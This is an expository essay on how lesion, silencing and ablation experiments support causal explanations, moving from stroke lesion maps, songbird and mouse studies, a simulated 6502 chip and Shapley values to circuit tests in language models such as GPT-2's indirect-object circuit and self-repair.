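With enough patients, researchers can map the damage that goes with a deficit. They compare patients who have the deficit with patients who don't, voxel by voxel, and mark the places where damage is much more common in the first group. This method treats damage in each place as independent of damage elsewhere, but a single blocked artery can damage many places at once.

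Suppose that damage to any part of area A causes a deficit, but damage to a neighbouring area, B, does not. Ten patients have strokes that destroy B and the front half of A, ten have strokes that destroy B and the back half of A, and another 20 have strokes outside both areas. The map will link the deficit most strongly to B, because all 20 patients with the deficit have damage there, while only ten have damage to the front of A and ten to the back.

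Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors are. Nobody knows for certain where a real function is located, so they invented functions and chose the locations themselves. They took brain scans from 581 stroke patients and picked one voxel. They labelled every patient whose stroke covered that voxel as having a deficit, ran the standard analysis, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the patch the analysis identified. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. The average error was 15.7 millimetres, which is enough to move a function into a different lobe.

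A single voxel is unrealistically small, so they also tried whole Brodmann areas, which are numbered divisions of the cortex based on differences in its cells. In this version, damage to at least a fifth of an area caused the deficit 90% of the time, and the average error was 15.9 millimetres. The errors in the single-voxel maps followed the branching of the arteries, so they didn't average out. A larger study, or a second study of similar patients, would repeat these errors and make the results look more certain.

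When a function depends on two areas, a lesion map can miss both. Researchers disagree about which damage causes visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. Some favour two separate areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes, and others favour a strip of the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either the frontal or the parietal area, and the standard analysis attributed it mostly to damage in the temporal strip. The analysis could therefore produce a map resembling the evidence for the temporal strip even if the strip had no role in neglect, though the simulation doesn't settle what causes the condition.

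The deficits in these simulations were artificial, and the researchers argue that real ones could only make the errors bigger. That doesn't quite follow, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. They propose a machine-learning method that uses the whole pattern of damage, across all voxels, to predict whether a patient has the deficit. This method found both true areas in the neglect simulation, but it needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and success with two areas doesn't guarantee success with five.

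### Instructive and permissive regions

The finch experiments led neuroscientists to separate two ways in which a behaviour can depend on a region. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) call a region instructive if it provides information that the brain uses to perform the task. A permissive region, such as Nif for song, doesn't provide that information, but when it suddenly goes quiet, another region can't work properly.

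Nif is therefore a background condition when explaining why a finch sings its syllables in one order rather than another, but it is the first thing to mention if the question is why the bird sang properly this morning and babbled after the injection.

Uva, a region of the thalamus, seems to be permissive in a more specific way. Trusel and colleagues silenced it with light while finches were singing. The birds finished the song they had begun but were less likely to start another. So Uva helps explain why a bird sings again, but not the order of the syllables.

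Earlier lesions had suggested a larger role for Uva. In *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions*, damage to Uva on both sides impaired song severely for at least 35 days. But Trusel and colleagues found that birds also lost their song after lesions that destroyed the tissue around Uva and only about a tenth of Uva. Birds that lost most of Uva but kept the surrounding tissue could sing again within about a week. If the earlier lesions spread beyond Uva, damage to Uva may have contributed little to the lasting impairment.

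If animals regain a behaviour after permanently losing a region, that doesn't show that the region was merely permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) argue in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other circuits can take over from an instructive region. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes finches in which researchers silenced about 70% of the neurons in HVC. Their songs became unrecognisable. The birds then spent ten days in silence, and when they sang again the songs were correct. Hardly anyone thinks HVC is merely permissive, so even recovery without practice isn't enough to show that a region is. The surviving neurons may have been able to reconstruct the sequence.

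Behaviour can return to normal even when the brain has not returned to its earlier state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that silencing many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted birds' song for 30 to 90 days, and that some HVC activity was still abnormal after the birds recovered.

Quintana and colleagues designed a better, three-stage test. They trained mice to detect faint patterns on a screen and used light to silence the primary visual cortex, V1. In the first stage, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse on those trials. In the second, they kept it silent throughout every session, for about an hour a day over six days. By the first full day, the mice's performance had largely recovered. In the third stage, they went back to silencing V1 on only a third of the trials.

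The last stage matters because the possible reasons for the recovery predict different results:

| Why the mice recovered | Effect of going back to occasional silencing |
|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and another region has adjusted to working without it | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, but the mice have switched to another route for good | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, and the mice use another route only while V1 is unavailable | The deficit returns |

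The deficit returned within a single session. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice use V1 by default and have a backup circuit. The deficit's return is harder to explain by an adjustment elsewhere in the brain that wore off between sessions, when V1 was active again. If that had happened, the mice should have done badly at the start of each day in the second stage, and they didn't.

The test is more informative when the deficit returns. If it had not returned, V1 could have been permissive, or the mice could have switched permanently. The light also reduced activity in V1 by only about three-quarters. Slonina and colleagues warn that activity often survives silencing and that nobody knows how other regions process it, so the mice may have learned to use what was left of V1's signal.

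Prolonged silencing may not be equivalent to a lesion either. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice that had learned to tell tones apart recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when researchers silenced it for the same length of time. Destroying tissue may trigger forms of compensation that silencing doesn't.

### "Necessary and sufficient" circuits

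Neuroscientists often call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if silencing the circuit abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating the circuit produces it. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, considers it misleading at best to conclude that a circuit that passes both tests explains the behaviour.

He objects to "sufficient" because the effect also depends on everything else going on in the animal. Flipping a switch isn't sufficient to light a room, because the room also needs a bulb, wiring and electricity. The experimenter has shown only that they didn't have to do anything else. The effect of stimulating HVC, for instance, depended on what the bird was doing. When Trusel and colleagues stimulated it with light in singing birds, the birds broke off on about 87% of trials and often started the song again from the beginning. In birds that were breathing quietly,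 the same stimulation produced no sound.

The term "necessary" has a similar problem. A circuit may be necessary for one task but not another, or necessary only until the brain adapts. Gomez-Marin adds that most of these results are averages over many trials and animals, so they may not hold for a given animal.

In the three-part system, a researcher who listed only the parts that were both necessary and sufficient would list none, because A and B are each sufficient but neither is necessary.

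Gomez-Marin argues more broadly that being able to switch a behaviour on and off is different from understanding it. He thinks neuroscientists need a better theory of behaviour before they look for its circuits. Interventions are still how researchers establish that a part is relevant, but they mislead when researchers treat them as the whole explanation.

Such experiments also leave open what the part contributes. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers marked the cells that were active while mice explored one box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in another. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the box. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the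 result, including storing the memory, pointing to a memory stored elsewhere in the cortex, and keeping similar memories apart. Ideally, an experimenter would hold the rest of the circuit steady while changing this part, but nobody can yet do that.

### Timing, recording and combining

One response to these problems is to control the silencing more carefully. Mace also describes a similar experiment in which Bernier and colleagues silenced the dentate gyrus at different times. Silencing it while mice were learning to fear a place impaired their memory of that place, but silencing it when they returned there didn't stop them remembering. These results rule out some of the candidate functions, at least for this task.

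*Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* examines whether a mouse's premotor cortex keeps track of time before a lick. Strong silencing causes a burst of activity when it ends, and the burst can trigger a movement. The researchers therefore limited the silencing to 0.6 seconds and released it gradually. They analysed only the first two days because the bursts grew with repetition. The mice licked about half a second late, as if their timing had paused. The researchers didn't think this delay alone could show what the area computes, and they also recorded its activity.

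A larger effect from stronger silencing is only limited evidence that a region performs the function being studied. When Otchy and colleagues gave two of their rats larger doses of muscimol, the rats stopped earning rewards altogether, even though rats can perform this task without that part of the brain.

Recording from other regions while silencing one is more useful, since that is how researchers discovered the effect of Nif on HVC. *Light Up the Brain* describes experiments on mice preparing to lick. Silencing the thalamus stopped almost all activity in the premotor cortex, and silencing the premotor cortex greatly reduced activity in the thalamus. Together, these results suggest that the two regions form a loop and that neither can sustain it alone. Either experiment by itself might have made one region seem to be in charge.

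The loop may include more regions. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disrupted the output of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and found that the premotor activity depended on it too. The activity came back quickly afterwards, even when they had disrupted both sides, so something outside the cerebellum must have kept enough information to restart it. The researchers suggest other areas of the cortex or the basal ganglia.

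Interventions can remove regions from the list of candidates as well as add them. In *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*, mice felt a touch on a whisker, waited, and then licked. Much of the cortex was active during the wait, mostly because the mice were already making small movements, but the activity the task required was largely confined to the same premotor area. Recordings alone would have suggested a much larger region. However, testing one area at a time can miss areas that are redundant with each other.

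Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that experiments that damage or silence a region are hardest to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Intervening on several regions at once helps. Slonina and colleagues describe a study in which severe problems in locating sounds appeared only when the experimenters silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area together. Researchers often attribute problems this severe to damage to the primary area.

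Combined lesions can also test whether two areas work together. In the crossed-lesion method, which Bell and Bultitude explain, experimenters remove one area from the left hemisphere and the other from the right. Each hemisphere still has one of the two areas, and the animal can usually still do the task because these remaining areas can communicate across the brain. If the animal fails once the experimenters cut the connections between the hemispheres, the task depends on communication between the two areas.

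It is hard to choose which areas to disable together. The frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus were an obvious pair, since stimulating either one moves the eyes. Without such a clue, an experimenter studying 200 regions would have 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three to try. Multi-site lesion analysis estimates each part's contribution from a manageable sample of combinations, but the true contributions in a brain are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

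## Tests on systems whose every part is known

Researchers can check a method for studying the brain by applying it to a system that people built or simulated and already understand. They run their experiments as if they knew nothing about the system, then compare their conclusions with how it actually works. Mah and colleagues did something similar when they invented deficits and tried to locate them on lesion maps.

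A failure in such a test is more informative than a success. If a method gives the wrong answer about a simple machine, researchers need a good reason to trust it on a brain. A method that gives the right answer may still fail on a brain, which could have features the machine lacks.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Brown imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that can't display a picture and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She is right that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

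Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar study on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. Another team had already stripped the casing from several of these chips with acid, photographed the silicon, and mapped 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of a single animal.

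They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were essential for two games, and 186 were essential for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

In a brain, those 186 transistors would look like an exciting discovery, since some of them seem to be for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The processor reads a game's instructions from memory one by one and carries them out, for instance by adding two numbers. A "Donkey Kong transistor" might belong to a circuit that adds, and Donkey Kong might be the only one of the three games that needs that circuit to start. If a fourth game needed it too, the name would no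 longer fit. Rathkopf made a similar complaint about naming brain areas after experimental tasks.

The damaged transistor explains why the chip starts Space Invaders but not Donkey Kong, without explaining how an undamaged chip runs Donkey Kong.

The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect can't be dismissed either. The test covered only the start of three games, so some may matter later or in other games. Others may have had no effect because of how the researchers damaged them. If a transistor is normally on throughout start-up, forcing it to stay on changes nothing, even if the chip couldn't start with it off.

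Perfect recordings didn't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a neuron's might, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one place helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers in the game Pitfall.

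"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compares these results with how engineering students understand a chip. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic. This account rarely mentions individual transistors, but engineers know which module occupies each area of the chip and how each module's output depends on its input. They can therefore explain what thousands of transistors contribute without describing each one.

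### How much a chip can say about a brain

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation and have a great deal of redundancy, whereas a processor is built to respond the same way every time and has far less redundancy. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many such differences and advise scepticism about generalising from chips to brains, but they also point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip's lower redundancy certainly should, since the brain's many backups are no reason to expect single lesions to work better there.

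A more serious difference is that the processor is general-purpose. Whatever is specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, so a search for it in the processor's transistors was bound to fail. People's ability to recognise faces depends at least partly on how their own neurons are connected, so the brain could have parts specific to faces. A transistor is also a poor match for a brain area containing millions of neurons. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the whole graphics chip might roughly separate one function from another, but deny that this would amount to understanding.

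"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have revealed more if the processor could have been made to repeat a single operation, such as addition. The lesions would then have shown which parts are needed for addition. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate an ability this way, because even simple tasks also involve attention, perception and movement.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, sees Jonas and Kording's study as an implicit criticism of how neuroscientists direct their effort. Neuroscientists work to get better data and more replicable analyses, but the two had ideal data and still couldn't explain the chip. Rubinov thinks the field should put more effort into finding truer models, and that researchers should test each proposed discovery against a benchmark model that includes what they already know.

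Rubinov demonstrates this with a toy network of brain regions, in which the proposed discovery is a "controllable core", a group of regions that a little stimulation can activate. The network scored 3.02 on a measure of this feature. Random networks that kept each region's number of connections typically scored 2.72, so the core looked important. But when the random networks also reproduced the known clusters of regions, they typically scored 3.00. The core was roughly what researchers should have expected from features they already knew about. Rubinov estimates that 56% of the network studies he assessed had accepted a feature without a test of this kind.

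Rubinov's test helps keep irrelevant features out of an explanation, because citing both the clusters and the core counts the same thing twice. It is less useful for finding omissions, because a benchmark can only include what researchers already know.

### Dividing the credit between A, B and C

The three-part system is small enough to test completely. Removing A, B or C alone leaves the output at 1, so single lesions don't distinguish the redundant A and B from the irrelevant C.

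*Lost in translation* describes a better way to think about systems in which many factors act together. A factor can matter because it is a necessary part of some set of factors that is enough to produce the result, even if other sets would also be enough. In this tiny system, A and B both matter in this sense because either one alone is enough to produce the output. C doesn't matter, because any set that produces the output with C would also produce it without C.

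This separates A from C but doesn't measure how much A contributes. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly, does. An experimenter starts with every part removed, puts the parts back one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

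*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* is the set of parts already in place when part *i* is added, and *v* is the output when only the parts in brackets work. The sum runs over all *n*! orders. Three parts have six orders:

| Order of adding | Change when A is added | Change when B is added | Change when C is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
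| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |

A and B each get half the credit, and C gets none. The values add up to the output of the whole system, interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never makes a difference gets zero.

But a single number for each part doesn't show how the parts work together. If the output required both A and B, whichever of the two came second would get the credit in every order, and the values would again be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. An experimenter can separate the two cases by taking what A and B contribute together and subtracting what each contributes when the other is missing. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either part is enough, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if both are required, which indicates that they depend on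 each other.

A value of zero doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant either. Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. If "up" counts as working and both switches start down, the first switch to go up turns the light on and the second turns it off. Each switch therefore adds 1 when it goes up first and subtracts 1 when it goes up second, which averages to zero, even though flipping either switch always changes the light.

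### One cut that does more harm than eleven

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network that plays Space Invaders. They produced the network by simulated evolution, which chose its connections as well as their strengths. It had 19 nodes, 51 connections and six possible actions, including doing nothing. Its average score was 337, well below the 1,652 for people but above the 148 for random play.

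First they removed each node and each connection one at a time, which took 70 lesions. Then they estimated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orderings of the nodes and 1,000 of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Removing node 0 alone made almost no difference to the score. Yet cutting the connection from node 0 back to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection. Removing the node also cut this loop, along with the node's ten other connections, so cutting the loop alone did far more harm than cutting all 11.

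The Shapley values ranked node 0 as the most important node and traced its importance to the loop. They also gave a large negative value to a connection into node 0 from an input node labelled −4. On average, the network played better without this connection when other parts were missing too. Single lesions had not revealed this effect, because cutting only this connection made no particular difference.

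Fakhar and Hilgetag then examined the network's activity to find out why. Node 0 is the "do nothing" action. The input from node −4 makes the network more likely to choose it, and the loop makes this less likely. Without the loop, node 0 often wins and the player stands still while the aliens shoot. Cutting the input as well restores the score, because nothing then activates node 0 strongly enough to win. Cutting only the input is harmless for the same reason.

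Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. The best-known case is the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit caused by the first. Some researchers attribute it to competition between brain regions that inhibit each other. The artificial network shows that competition alone can produce such an effect, since its connections were fixed and couldn't adapt to damage.

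The result also shows that an explanation may have to include an input that looks irrelevant. The network needs its loop only to hold back the input from node −4, and that input looks irrelevant in every experiment that leaves the loop intact. Someone could therefore correctly report that the network needs the loop without knowing why.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture. That is fair if the aim is to measure each part's contribution across many states of damage. But the single lesion of node 0 correctly showed a narrower point, that the otherwise intact network doesn't need that node to play as well as it does. The Shapley value averages over networks with many parts missing, and most of those networks would never occur in normal play, so a high value doesn't mean that the intact network depends on the part.

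They also found that agreement between methods can create false confidence. Single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to cause the largest changes in which nodes were active together. These changes didn't track the Shapley values, so they might mislead a researcher who took them as independent support for the single-lesion ranking. In a later study of toy examples and artificial networks, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) report that a unit's activity can differ from its contribution because of what the rest of the network does with the unit's signal.

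### Too many combinations to test

A brain divided into 300 regions has 44,850 pairs of regions. It has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of regions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to ever test them all. Even the 51 connections in the Space Invaders network have more than two quadrillion subsets.

Sampling helps because the accuracy of an average depends on how many orders researchers sample and how much the results vary, not how many orders exist. If adding a part always changes the output by 0 or 1, 1,000 random orders will usually give its Shapley value to within about 0.03. For 300 regions, this would take up to 300,000 combinations of lesions, which is feasible in a fast simulation but not in animals. Tests of animal behaviour are also noisy. Fakhar and Hilgetag had their network play 16 games for each combination and could repair it perfectly afterwards.

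A random sample of orders can easily miss an effect that depends on a rare combination of parts. Suppose a part matters only when five particular parts are working and five others are not. The effect appears only in orders that add the first five before the part and the other five after it, which is one order in 2,772. A sample of 1,000 orders has about a 70% chance of containing none of these. The part's Shapley value would be tiny even if every order were tested, but the part would still be important if the brain spent much of its time in the one state where it mattered.

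The average also doesn't filter out background conditions. If every game needs the chip's clock, the clock will get a high value for Donkey Kong. To exclude such parts, researchers would have to measure a contrast between two behaviours instead of overall success.

Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest using simulations to predict which regions and connections matter most, then testing those predictions in living brains. This works only if the simulation responds to damage as the brain does, and matching the brain's normal activity doesn't guarantee that. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether models respond correctly, using artificial reference circuits whose connections the researchers knew. In one circuit, area B sent no signals back to area A, so silencing B should not have changed the hit rate. But in one kind of network reconstructed from the circuits,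 silencing B turned every trial into a hit. Networks with more biological constraints came closer to the right answer.

The fruit fly is an intermediate case between a chip and a human brain. *Connectomes* describes a simulation based on a map of the connections in a fly's whole brain. Researchers silenced and activated neurons in the simulation, and experiments on living flies confirmed its predictions. But a map of connections shows only which neurons can affect one another, so researchers still have to intervene to learn how strongly they do.

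### Frogs that behave alike but differ inside

Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal reductionism and causal structures* that even a full account of what every neuron does can leave out some causes. Their examples are simulated "frogs" that eat small bugs on the left or right and have to escape from a super-bug, a left-bug and a right-bug joined together. The frogs usually jump left for a left-bug, right for a right-bug, and over a super-bug.

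Two frog species behave this way but have different brains. F3 frogs have three central neurons, one for each kind of bug. F2 frogs have only a left-bug neuron and a right-bug neuron. A super-bug makes both fire, and together they trigger the jump over it. An experimenter could therefore find a super-bug neuron in an F3 frog but not in an F2 frog, so the same behaviour doesn't imply the same parts.

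A third species, F1, consists of half-frogs with one central neuron each. If a left half-frog and a right half-frog happen to be side by side in front of a super-bug, each leaps in its own direction and both escape.

Someone who knows exactly what makes each neuron in an F2 frog fire, and what happens when it does, can predict everything the frog will do. But Grasso and colleagues object that a neuron-by-neuron account never identifies the super-bug as a cause, since the left half of the bug explains one neuron's firing and the right half explains the other's. Such an account also treats the F2 frog the same way as two half-frogs that escaped by luck.

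Under one proposal, a group of neurons counts as a mechanism in its own right if splitting it into independent parts would make its cause or effect less probable. The pair of neurons in an F2 frog passes this test, but the pair in two half-frogs fails, because separating those neurons makes no difference. A complete causal account would identify every group that passes. To find these groups, researchers would have to perturb subsets of the system in every possible way and check the effects of splitting them.

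The frogs show clearly that prediction and causal explanation are different goals. Whether the pair of neurons has a cause of its own is more debatable, because the rules come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that not everyone accepts. A mechanist could reply that an ordinary explanation of the F2 frog already includes its organisation, with two neurons controlling the movements of one body, and that this distinguishes it from two half-frogs. Both sides should still agree that a list that gives each neuron a separate job would be incomplete.

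Grasso and colleagues' standard is also far harder to meet than the requirement to include every relevant part. With 300 regions, researchers would have to examine the same 2³⁰⁰ subsets as before, but in different states. Many questions don't need such an account. To explain why an F2 frog jumped over a bug rather than to the left, it is enough to say that its left-bug and right-bug neurons both fired.

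## Tests of circuits inside language models

Researchers have about as much access to a language model as Jonas and Kording had to their simulated chip. They can read every number the model computes, change any of them, restore it exactly and repeat the experiment on thousands of sentences. But the model's circuits come from training rather than design, so researchers have no blueprint to check their conclusions against. Instead, they have developed tests that a proposed circuit can fail.

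### Removing everything except the circuit

In the standard test of a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether what is left still produces the behaviour, whereas in a lesion study, experimenters remove the part they are interested in. The circuit test is close to the one Baetu recommended, because parts missing from the explanation can't contribute to the result. It also covers all those parts at once rather than one at a time.

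The result depends on what researchers replace the ablated activity with. Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a part's output is 10.4 when a sentence mentions Mary and 9.6 when it mentions John, and a later part works properly only if it receives something close to 10. If the names are equally common, mean ablation supplies 10, which removes the information about the name but keeps the later part working. Resampling supplies 10.4 or 9.6 at random, with the same effect. Zero ablation supplies 0, which also removes the information but stops the later part from working, so the first part would look important even if the name made no difference to the behaviour. Silencing Nif in finches misled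 experimenters in a similar way.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, prefer resampling. They argue that researchers who say a part doesn't matter mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that nothing depends on that output. Resampling tests that claim using values the part actually produces, whereas an average may be a value it never produces, for instance if the part is always fully on or fully off.

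### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of test to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model was tiny by 2022 standards, but their circuit became the most studied one in any language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task they studied as a test case.

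The task is to supply the last word of a sentence about two people. A typical sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with John giving a drink to someone, so the last word should be "Mary". Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured how far the logit for the right name exceeded that for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and it scored higher 99.3% of the time.

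To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been helping. They then looked for the heads that influenced the helpful ones, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

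1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has appeared twice.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this information to reduce the weight that later heads give to John.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

The evidence for the last step is strong. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these negative heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

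The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. The paper's figure is 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each word position, and each head in the circuit matters at only a few positions.

Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average output on the three-name sentences. These sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name, so the averages preserve information about grammar but not about who received the drink. The circuit alone produced 87% of the model's logit difference.

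Throughout this experiment, Wang and colleagues left all of GPT-2 small's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) running. These process the numbers for each word separately. The 87% figure therefore doesn't measure the 26 heads' share of the model's computation. Ablating one MLP at a time did little harm, except in the first layer, but when the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They left the role of the MLPs to future work.

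The explanation predicted a new weakness. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. The wrong name originally scored higher in 0.7% of cases. Adding a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", raised that share to 23.4%, while adding one that repeated John instead lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this change without knowing the circuit, but the direction of both effects supports their account.

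### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers, so they ablated the three they had found all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated for the loss. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four had done various things, such as copying both names equally.

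A circuit could therefore reproduce the model's normal performance while leaving out all the backups. The researchers proposed three criteria to detect such omissions. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only the parts in circuit *C* work normally, let *M* be the whole model, and let *C*∖*K* mean *C* without the parts in set *K*.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*.
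- Minimality: for every part *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other parts in *C* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

In the three-part system, where the output is 1 if A, B or both work, someone might propose that the circuit is just A. The completeness test compares this circuit with the whole system after the same parts have gone from both:

| Proposed circuit | Parts removed from both | Circuit's output | Whole system's output |
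|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | None | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | A | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | None | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | A or B | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit but not the whole system. The circuit {A, B} matches the whole system in every case. The circuit {A, B, C} does too, but it isn't minimal, because removing C never changes anything.

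The indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, but it was easy to prove incomplete. When the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better. The full circuit passed this test and also passed when they removed random sets of heads.

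The circuit failed a harder test. Its 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers searched for bad cases by adding parts to *K* one at a time, each time choosing the part that widened the gap most. For some of the sets they found, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the missing parts were doing. Every part of the circuit passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of about 1%.

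Whether an explanation needs the backups depends on the question. The ordinary name movers may be most of the answer to why the intact model's next word was "Mary" rather than "John". The backups are essential to explaining why the model still gets it right without the ordinary name movers. The completeness test always covers damaged models as well as intact ones, so a circuit can fail it and still describe normal operation fairly well.

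### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They didn't know whether other tasks would show the same compensation.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that after researchers ablated a whole layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for this effect in ordinary text, ablating one head at a time. In the model Pythia-1B, they did this across a million tokens (words and word fragments).

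An attention head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through other parts of the model. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and nothing compensates, replacing its output with an unrelated one should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have compensated for the remaining 0.3, which is called self-repair. In tests of several models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the correct token's logit rose.

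Some of this repair involves no backup part at all. Just before the output, the model divides its running total of all the parts' contributions by a measure of the total's size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by:

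(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × *logit* + (*S*/*S*′) × Δ*D*

Suppose a logit is 15 and a head's direct effect on it is 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the LayerNorm divisor from *S* to *S*′, with *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02, the logit becomes (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Another part comes from small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

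A language model compensates for an ablated attention head while processing the same sentence, whereas a brain can take days to recover from a lesion. A head can therefore make a large direct contribution and still seem unimportant when researchers ablate it. This weakens any argument that a head is irrelevant because the model still works without it.

### How the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same one. It then retests several published circuits in different ways.

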